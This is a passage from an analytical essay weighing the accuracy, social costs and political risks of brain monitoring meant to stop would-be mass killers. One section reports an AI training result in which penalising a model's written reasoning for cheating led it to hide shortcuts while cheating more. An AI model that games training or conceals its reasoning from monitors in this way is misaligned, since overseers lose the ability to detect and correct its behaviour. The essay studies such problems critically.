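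Human observers do no better. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined SPOT, an airport programme whose officers watched passengers for suspicious behaviour. It reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies from 60 years of research, and later testified that people detected deception 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. This weakens any scheme that relies on officers to question the people a scanner has flagged. Schneier asks how anyone could clear themselves of a crime they have not yet committed, and an honest denial would be of little use if the officer could not recognize it.

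### Lies and memories in the brain

A brain scan might seem a more promising way to detect lies than a pulse, since it measures the organ that produces them. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested lie detection with functional MRI on 33 volunteers. Each volunteer saw two ways of dividing money with a partner, who could not see the options, and sent the partner a message about which one to choose. In the deception game, the message made a claim that could be false, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In a control game with the same payoffs, the message stated only a preference, so a volunteer could be selfish without lying.

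A computer trained on the deception game could tell a person's average scan while lying from their average scan while honest 78.8 per cent of the time. For single choices, it scored 0.57 on the same kind of accuracy index used for the polygraph, barely above chance. It also predicted selfish choices in the control game almost as well as it predicted lies, and it could not tell a lie from an honest selfish choice. So much of what it detected was selfishness or something that accompanies it. Lee and colleagues partly fixed this by training a new version to be unable to predict choices in the control game. A detector of murderous plans would need similar controls for anger, fear of the scanner, crime fiction and everything else that resembles plotting, and engineers would have to think of each one in advance.

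*Castles in the Sky?* (2026), a review of about 20 years of such research, concludes that functional MRI is not suited for use as a lie detector, partly because differences between groups do not establish whether a particular person told a particular lie, and partly because uncooperative people can easily use countermeasures. EEG studies have produced some better results. PsyPost's *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing to tell a lie* describes one in which researchers tried to identify which kind of personal information each of 32 volunteers was lying about. They were right for 24, wrong for one and reached no conclusion for seven, but they had told the volunteers when to lie.

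Memory detection, which Rissman and Murphy (2024) distinguish from lie detection, looks for signs of recognition, as the brain-wave test in the *Selvi* case did. Many EEG versions rely on the P300, a response that appears about a third of a second after a person sees something significant to them. *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses* (Farwell, Richardson and Richardson, 2012) reported no errors in 76 tests. In *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012) accused Farwell of misrepresenting the technique's scientific status in an earlier review. Even if the reported results are accurate, 76 tests without an error are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 4 per cent. Researchers would have to test about 30,000 innocent people without a single false alarm to be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate was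 below 1 in 10,000.

The bigger problem is that the examiner has to know what to show. After a murder, police can show a suspect a photograph of the weapon and see whether the suspect recognizes it. They cannot do this for an attack they do not know about. Some of Farwell's tests identified explosives experts by what they knew, but people who defuse bombs have the same knowledge as people who plant them.

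Combining several measurements might provide the independent check that the polygraph lacked. However, *Multimodal detection of concealed information in rapid serial visual presentation* (2026) found that adding pupil measurements to EEG did not substantially improve detection overall, although each measure made up for some of the other's limitations.

### From a thought to an act

Even a scanner that identified violent thoughts perfectly would reveal little about who was dangerous. In *Homicidal Fantasies* (1993), Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked American students whether they had ever fantasized about killing someone, and 73 per cent of the men and 66 per cent of the women said yes. Murderers kill about 6 people per 100,000 worldwide each year. Even if every victim had a different killer, only about one adult in 200 would commit murder in a lifetime, which means that more than a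 hundred people have imagined killing someone for each person who does it.

The data on suicide are better because researchers can ask people about both the thought and the attempt. Matthew Nock and colleagues (2008) surveyed nearly 85,000 adults in 17 countries. About 9 per cent had seriously considered suicide at some time, and 2.7 per cent had attempted it. A meta-analysis of 365 studies from 50 years of research, by Joseph Franklin and colleagues (2017), found that the known risk factors predicted who would attempt suicide only slightly better than chance.

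A brain-scanning study that seemed to do much better was retracted by its journal in 2023. In the study, published in 2017, Marcel Just and colleagues reported that a computer could distinguish 17 suicidal young people from 17 others with 91 per cent accuracy, using scans taken while they thought about words such as "death". The retraction came after Timothy Verstynen and Konrad Kording showed that the team's method of choosing which brain data to use could make the accuracy look far better than it was. This is a particular danger when a study has few people and many measurements of each brain.

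A settled intention predicts action better than a fantasy does, but not reliably. Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb estimate in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016) that people carry out their intentions about half the time. The research behind this estimate mostly concerns ordinary goals such as exercising. Nobody knows the figure for mass murder, which is harder to carry out and which most people would be much more reluctant to go through with. If it were also half, a scanner that detected intentions perfectly would still be wrong about half the people it identified as future attackers.

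Engineers would also need examples to train a detector. Reproducible studies linking brains to traits "Require Thousands of Individuals", according to the title of an article by Scott Marek and colleagues cited in the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for US judges. No individual or small group has ever killed a million people, so there are no known examples of what Bostrom fears. Known examples are few even for ordinary terrorism. The FBI has used a questionnaire to judge whether someone is a likely terrorist, and hoped to improve its weighting by sharing data with four allied countries, according to The Intercept's *48 Questions the FBI Uses to Determine if Someone Is a Likely Terrorist* (2017), which also mentions a study of radicalization that drew on about 1,400 cases. These people differ greatly in motives and methods, many are dead, and hardly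 any had their brains scanned while they planned. Engineers would have to train a detector on volunteers who were pretending, as was done with FAST, and could find out whether it recognized real plotters only by using it.

### Telling a plan from a fantasy

Defenders of brain monitoring can reply that a continuous recording would show more than passing thoughts. Someone planning an attack thinks about it for days or weeks, chooses a place, notices an obstacle and works out a way round it. This planning might look like a daydream in a single scan but could be recognizable over a month of recordings.

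Nock and colleagues' survey gives this reply some support. Among people who had considered suicide, 56 per cent of those who had made a plan went on to attempt it, compared with 15 per cent of those who had not. A plan was therefore a much better sign of a later attempt than the thought alone. But many people who made a plan never attempted suicide, and some attempted it without one.

The persistence of violent thoughts would, by itself, be a misleading sign of danger. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts of hurting others. These thoughts horrify them and can return every day for years. Ayelet Ruscio and colleagues (2010) found obsessions about harm in about a quarter of Americans who had ever had the disorder. If 1% of people worldwide have OCD and a quarter of those have such thoughts, that is 20 million people, or 2,500 for every plotter. A monitor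 that looked for repeated thoughts of violence would flag many of them, and knowing about the monitor could easily become part of their obsession.

Detailed thoughts about an attack do not show that someone intends to carry it out either. A thriller writer may spend a year working out how to poison a reservoir, and the engineer who protects the reservoir has to think through the same attack. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention differs from a mere desire because it controls what a person does. Someone who intends to poison the reservoir stops asking whether to do it, looks for the means, and drops other plans that would get in the way. The writer works all this out for a character without changing her own plans.

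The monitor would therefore have to detect commitment. It would need to distinguish "I will do this on Friday" from "he does this on Friday" and from "I would do this if they evicted me". It would also have to detect when somebody gave up a plan. Today's decoders can't do any of this. Even if a future one could, the clearest evidence of commitment would be the person starting to act on the plan, which a camera might also record.

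### What a scanner would add to cameras

Where cameras already record everyone, a brain scanner would help stop only attackers who give no usable sign in what they say or do, so its value depends on how many such attackers there are.

Past attackers have usually given signs. In a study for the FBI, James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun (2018) found that 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States had each shown, on average, four or five kinds of worrying behaviour that other people noticed. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill and colleagues found that in 64 per cent of 119 cases of lone-actor terrorism, the attacker had told friends or family that they intended to engage in terrorism-related activities. A freedom tag would have recorded those conversations. Groups have to communicate, so microphones would be even more likely to pick up the five people in "moderately easy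 bio-doom".

The FBI study also contains the best evidence for adding a scanner. Where investigators could establish the timing, 77 per cent of the attackers had spent at least a week planning, but only 46 per cent had spent at least a week on preparations such as getting weapons. Some attackers therefore seem to have planned for days before they did much to prepare, and a scanner that recognized plans could have given the police more time. But the investigators could date the planning only because it had left traces outside the attacker's head, such as a diary or a remark to a friend, and cameras and microphones could have picked up many of them.

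Suppose cameras alone would catch 90 per cent of the 8,000 plotters. Adding the scanner would find 792 of the remaining 800, but it would still raise the same 8 million false alarms. About 10,000 innocent people would be flagged for each additional plotter found, ten times the ratio for the scanner on its own. Even this is optimistic, because plotters careful enough to escape the cameras would probably also be the best at misleading a scanner.

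The scanner would work much better if it were used only on people already under suspicion. If there were a million suspects and one in a thousand was a plotter, the same device would flag 990 plotters and 999 innocent people, so nearly half of its alarms would be right. It would also clear 998,001 innocent suspects, some of whom might welcome the test. The improvement comes entirely from testing a group in which plotters are more common, and it doesn't require anyone else to wear a scanner.

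Defenders of universal monitoring still have one good reply, which is that a scanner fitted after someone becomes a suspect can't show what they were thinking last month. A state that recorded everybody could keep the recordings sealed and open only the suspect's. This would keep most of the improvement in accuracy and let investigators look back over months of possible planning. But the state would have to store the recorded thoughts of 8 billion people, including the great majority whom nobody would ever suspect, and the scheme wouldn't work with a device that overwrites its recordings within seconds.

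## What monitoring would do to people, and who would hold the power

People would know that something was reading their thoughts, even if the state sealed its recordings or deleted them within seconds. No population has ever lived like that, so the nearest evidence concerns people who learned that somebody might be watching what they read, said or did.

### Reading about car bombs after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, about the National Security Agency's surveillance of the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, treated the news as a natural experiment and looked for a chilling effect in traffic to Wikipedia. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear attracting official attention. According to The Washington Times (2016), Penney examined 48 articles on terrorism-related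 subjects, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban".

Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the period before an event and another to the period after it. He found an immediate drop in June 2013 and a change in the longer trend, which suggests that the effect lasted. *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, where Penney was a fellow, puts the drop at nearly 30 per cent and says it was larger for topics that people rated as especially sensitive, but Common Dreams (2016) gives 20 per cent for the same study.

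Other measures of behaviour changed less. The Standard mentions earlier research that found a 5 per cent drop in Google searches for sensitive terms, and Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that a similar dip disappeared after a few months. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Sören Preibusch, 2015) found that public interest in protecting privacy rose only briefly.

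A time series also can't separate Snowden's effect from the effects of other events around the same time. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, and some of the later fall may just have been that interest wearing off. Penney compared the terrorism articles with other groups of articles, which helps but can't fully isolate Snowden's effect.

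Courts have been harder to convince of chilling effects than newspapers. Penney recounts that in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to army surveillance because a "subjective" chill, without a specific harm, was not enough to sue over. Ruth could at least cite the device on her head as a specific harm.

### Experiments on being watched

Experiments can rule out coincidences, though most measure what people say they would do. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants that the government might monitor what they did online. She then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it. The reminder mainly affected those who thought surveillance was justified, making them less willing to speak when they believed most people disagreed with them. In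 *Privacy and the Panopticon* (2019), Stoycheff and colleagues reported that awareness of surveillance discouraged lawful political activity as well as crime, but they again measured intentions.

Some well-known findings about being watched have not held up. Melissa Bateson and colleagues reported in 2006 that staff in a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box when a picture of eyes hung above it. Two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) found that such pictures do not make people more generous, though Keith Dear and colleagues (2019) found that they reduce antisocial behaviour by about a third. A picture of eyes is a much weaker stimulus than a police scanner, so we can infer little from these results about how people would respond to a scanner.

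None of this research measured thinking. Kiley Seymour and colleagues (2024) came closer by timing how quickly 54 volunteers noticed faces that gradually became visible. Those who knew that cameras were filming them noticed the faces almost a second sooner, and did not realize they were faster. If the result holds up in larger studies, being watched can change mental processes that people don't control.

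Psychologists have also tested people who believed that a machine could detect their real attitudes. In the "bogus pipeline", which Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced in 1971, an experimenter connects volunteers to a convincing fake of such a machine. Neal Roese and David Jamieson (1993) combined 31 of these studies and found that the method increased volunteers' admissions of unflattering attitudes, such as prejudice, by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, presumably because hiding them seemed pointless. Brain monitoring might therefore make people more candid in conversation, as long as they feared nothing worse than embarrassment.

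People who feared arrest for their thoughts would have a reason to avoid them, but Wegner's white bear experiment suggests that they would fail. The Wikipedia studies are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a brain scanner, because people can choose not to open an article.

Surveillance backed by real penalties did lasting harm in East Germany. The Stasi, the secret police, recruited informers more intensively in some districts than in others, so Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. Counties with more informers had lower trust, electoral turnout and incomes, and the differences outlasted the regime by many years. Part of the damage must have come from learning that friends and colleagues were informers. Brain monitoring by machine would not need informers, so it might do less harm to people's trust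 in one another, but no less to their trust in the state.

### Headsets for workers, drivers and pupils

Some employers and schools already use brain sensors, and much of what is known about their use comes from press reports. In 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese factories, a power company and the military were using sensors in caps and helmets to monitor workers' emotions. The power company credited the sensors with about 2 billion yuan in extra profit, but published no data to verify this. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* filmed pupils at a primary school in Jinhua wearing EEG headbands whose lights changed colour with their supposed level of concentration. Teachers and parents received the concentration scores. The local authorities halted the trial after public criticism.

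The case for fatigue sensors is stronger because drowsiness changes EEG signals in well-understood ways. The Australian company SmartCap sells a headband that warns drivers and miners when they are close to falling asleep. Farahany has said that more than 5,000 companies monitor employees for fatigue in this way, but that figure doesn't measure how many accidents the product has prevented.

Suzanne Dikker and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 high school students with portable EEG during 11 lessons and found that the students' brain activity was more similar when they were more engaged. This finding about volunteers in one class doesn't validate a commercial score that a teacher could use to rebuke a particular child.

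The best evidence on how monitoring affects people comes from ordinary electronic monitoring at work, such as software that counts keystrokes. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 workers. They found essentially no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01) and a small positive correlation between monitoring and stress (0.11). Brain sensors might have larger effects, but nobody has run a comparable study of them.

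All these devices estimate a general state such as tiredness, so they reveal nothing about whether a driver is planning a murder. Their use does show how hard it can be to withhold consent. A miner who may lose a shift by refusing the headband, or a child whose whole class is wearing one, cannot easily say no.

### Punishing what a monitor finds

A monitor may become less informative once people are penalized for what it detects. AI developers have met this problem when they read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, looking for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes Google's approach to safety for a new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage about training on written reasoning.

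In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating appeared 61 per cent less often, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The model left 36.4 per cent of its shortcuts unmentioned, up from 11.2 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

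The comparison with people is limited. A model's written reasoning is text it produces, so it is more like Ruth's diary, which she could stop keeping, than her brain activity. Training also directly adjusts a model's internal numbers after each of many attempts, while a frightened citizen would have to work out how to fool a decoder with almost no feedback. The model also may not have intended to hide anything.

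If employers copied only the digital persons who passed inspection, then after many rounds of copying, the population would consist of minds that the inspector never flagged. Some would be harmless, and others would have harmful plans in a form the inspector could not recognize. The inspector could slow this down by keeping its alarms secret, but the police would reveal an alarm as soon as they acted on it.

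### Finding dissent before anyone voices it

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks what would let a totalitarian government last. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed from within after their leaders died and less committed successors took over. Richer and freer countries abroad also made it harder to believe in the system. Caplan worries that new technology and a world government could remove these weaknesses. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand.

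A ruler who could read thoughts could choose a successor who really believed in the regime. He could also find disloyal generals, who have been a greater danger to dictators than crowds have. Milan Svolik (2012) counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and other members of the regime removed 205 of them.

Ordinary opponents of a government depend on secrecy too. Timur Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that the communist governments of eastern Europe fell so suddenly because people who despised them had pretended to be loyal. Each opponent underestimated how many others there were until crowds appeared in the streets, and the governments were surprised as well. With brain monitoring, a government would know how many opponents it had and who they were, while the opponents would still not know about one another.

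A scanner that was useless against mass murderers might work well against dissenters, because dissent is common. Suppose one person in ten dislikes the government, and the scanner again recognizes 99 per cent of its targets and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. In a city of a million, it would correctly flag 99,000 people and wrongly flag 900. Even a crude scanner that caught 80 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent would be right about nearly half the people it flagged, and a dictator may not care much about the people wrongly flagged. The police would also know what to look for, because they could scan everybody's reaction to a picture of the president. They couldn't do the same with a plot they didn't know about.

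In July 2022 a research institute in Hefei, China, said it had developed software to judge Communist Party members' loyalty from their facial expressions and brain waves, according to press reports. It soon deleted the announcement. There is no published evidence that the system worked, but the announcement shows that some people want to build one that does.

The evidence on cameras is firmer. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. Xu Xu (2021) argued, using a model and data from Chinese counties, that digital surveillance leads dictators to arrest more of their opponents and spend less on public goods. Dictators who can't identify their opponents have to spend more to keep the general population reasonably content.

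Bostrom acknowledges that a harmful ideology capturing a world government could be "game over for political progress". He also imagines a centralized AI police force that could suppress any resistance, and robots that replaced human workers. A ruler with both would no longer need his people's labour or his soldiers' obedience, although Bostrom thinks he would usually also have less reason to kill them. Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, one dominant superpower could impose the system on everybody else, so Bostrom's argument doesn't require a legitimate authority.

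Sparrow doubts that governments would use control over motives for good, and part of his argument also applies to a machine that only reads motives. He expects that making people docile would be much easier than making them act for the right reasons. Identifying critics likewise seems easier than identifying murderers. Sparrow also predicts that rulers would use a bogus science of moral enhancement to claim moral superiority. With brain monitoring, a president could publish his own clean scan and his rival's suspicious one. Sparrow argues more broadly that a society would need strong democratic institutions and a well-educated public before it could trust a government with such power, and that a society that had both might be able to manage without it.

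Oppression could also increase the danger that monitoring is meant to reduce. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed membership and that totalitarianism radicalizes people into joining it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens. The residual would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit of a scanner that stopped 99 per cent of attackers, but it would only have to double if the scanner stopped half.

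### Building early, and watching the rulers

Bostrom replies that a well-intentioned system might make tyranny less likely, because a careful system built in calmer times could take the place of a crude one that a frightened government would otherwise build during a crisis. This is plausible, since Britain's Parliament passed the law on control orders in under three weeks. But a crisis can also strike after the careful system exists. A government that would have built a bad system from nothing could more quickly remove the safeguards from a good one. The reply therefore works only if removing the safeguards is harder than building a new system.

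David Brin proposes a different protection in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He describes two future cities full of cameras. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any public camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin argues that cameras are coming anyway, and that citizens will stay free only if they can watch the powerful in return.

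Schneier argued in 2008 that equal information does not produce equal power. A police officer who knows everything about you can arrest you, but you can do very little with the same knowledge about the officer. Experiments with police body cameras give mixed evidence on whether watching officers restrains them. In an early trial in Rialto, California, officers who wore cameras used force about half as often. But when David Yokum and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned cameras among more than 2,000 officers in Washington, D.C., they found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints.

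Monitoring rulers' brains could reveal plans that filming them would miss, such as a president's secret plan to cancel an election. Jackson's argument also suggests that leaders who wore the scanner would have a reason to keep the monitoring mild. But the public could not read a president's whole mind without also learning military secrets, so it would have to rely on a narrow answer from a sealed device. Whoever ran that device could cover up a plot or threaten to report the president. Like the elected assembly overseeing the God Machine, the supervisors would depend on whoever controlled the machine. Monitoring rulers would protect the public only if people outside the government could check the device and had the power to remove a president who failed its test.

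### Human inspectors and digital inspectors

If every inspector were a biological human, digital persons would be subject to officials who could read their minds far better than they could read the officials' minds. A fast upload might also spend weeks of her life locked up while an inspector took an hour to study an alarm. The inspectors would need software to do most of the reading, so the people who wrote it would have much of the inspectors' power.

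If every inspector were digital, biological humans would be in the weaker position. A government could copy one loyal inspector a million times, whereas the Stasi needed tens of thousands of employees and even more informers. Large human police forces contain people who leak documents or refuse to shoot, and this has sometimes saved demonstrators. A million copies of one mind would probably all refuse or all obey. They would also supervise one another poorly, because they would share blind spots and loyalties. However, outsiders could inspect a digital inspector much more thoroughly than a human one.

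The safest system seems to be a mixed one, in which a biological human and a digital person, chosen by different institutions, must both approve each search. Neither group could then use the system against the other. It would still do little to protect a minority that both groups disliked, such as uploads who belonged to an unpopular religion.

### Weighing the risks

Someone who is willing to compare these dangers can write the choice as an inequality. A state should monitor only if

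r × C > t × T + P

where r is the fall in the probability of catastrophe and C is the loss that a catastrophe would cause. On the other side, t is the rise in the probability of tyranny, T is the loss under tyranny, and P is the certain loss of privacy, including any self-censorship. Bostrom's point about building early amounts to a claim that t could be negative. Defenders of an absolute right to mental privacy would reject the whole comparison.

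All quantities in this example are invented except the lengths of the two historical regimes. The example covers 8 billion people over a century. A catastrophe would kill 4 billion people, who would each lose 40 years of life, for a total of 160 billion life-years. Monitoring lowers its probability from 10 to 5 per cent. Living under a scanner makes each year 0.1 per cent worse, as if it were about nine hours shorter. Monitoring also raises the probability of a world tyranny by one percentage point. A year under that tyranny is worth half an ordinary year, so each year of it is equivalent to losing 4 billion life-years.

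| Term | Calculation | Life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer catastrophes | 5% × 160 billion | 8 billion gained |
| Loss of privacy | 8 billion people × 100 years × 0.1% | 0.8 billion lost |
| Tyranny lasting 12 years, like Nazi Germany | 1% × 48 billion | 0.48 billion lost |
| Tyranny lasting 74 years, like Soviet rule | 1% × 296 billion | 2.96 billion lost |
| Tyranny lasting 1,000 years, as Caplan fears | 1% × 4,000 billion | 40 billion lost |

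Monitoring passes the test easily if the tyranny would last as long as either historical regime, but fails by a factor of five if it would last a thousand years. The result changes from pass to fail at 180 years. Doubling the loss of privacy would lower that threshold only to 160 years, so the result depends mainly on how long the tyranny would last. Thought-reading would also be most likely to increase this quantity, because it would remove several of the ways past regimes ended.

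Two changes to the assumptions would matter as much. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the loss would include all the future generations who would otherwise have lived, and even a thousand-year tyranny might be a smaller loss. Someone who would give up a week of every year to avoid the scanner would put the loss of privacy at about 15 billion life-years, and would reject monitoring even if there were no risk of tyranny.

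The example also compares brain monitoring with doing nothing, although a state could use cameras and control dangerous materials instead. If those measures achieved nine-tenths of the reduction in risk, adding brain scanners would save only 0.8 billion more life-years. The example assigns the same value to the harm from lost privacy, so any added risk of tyranny, however brief, would mean the scanners did more harm than good.
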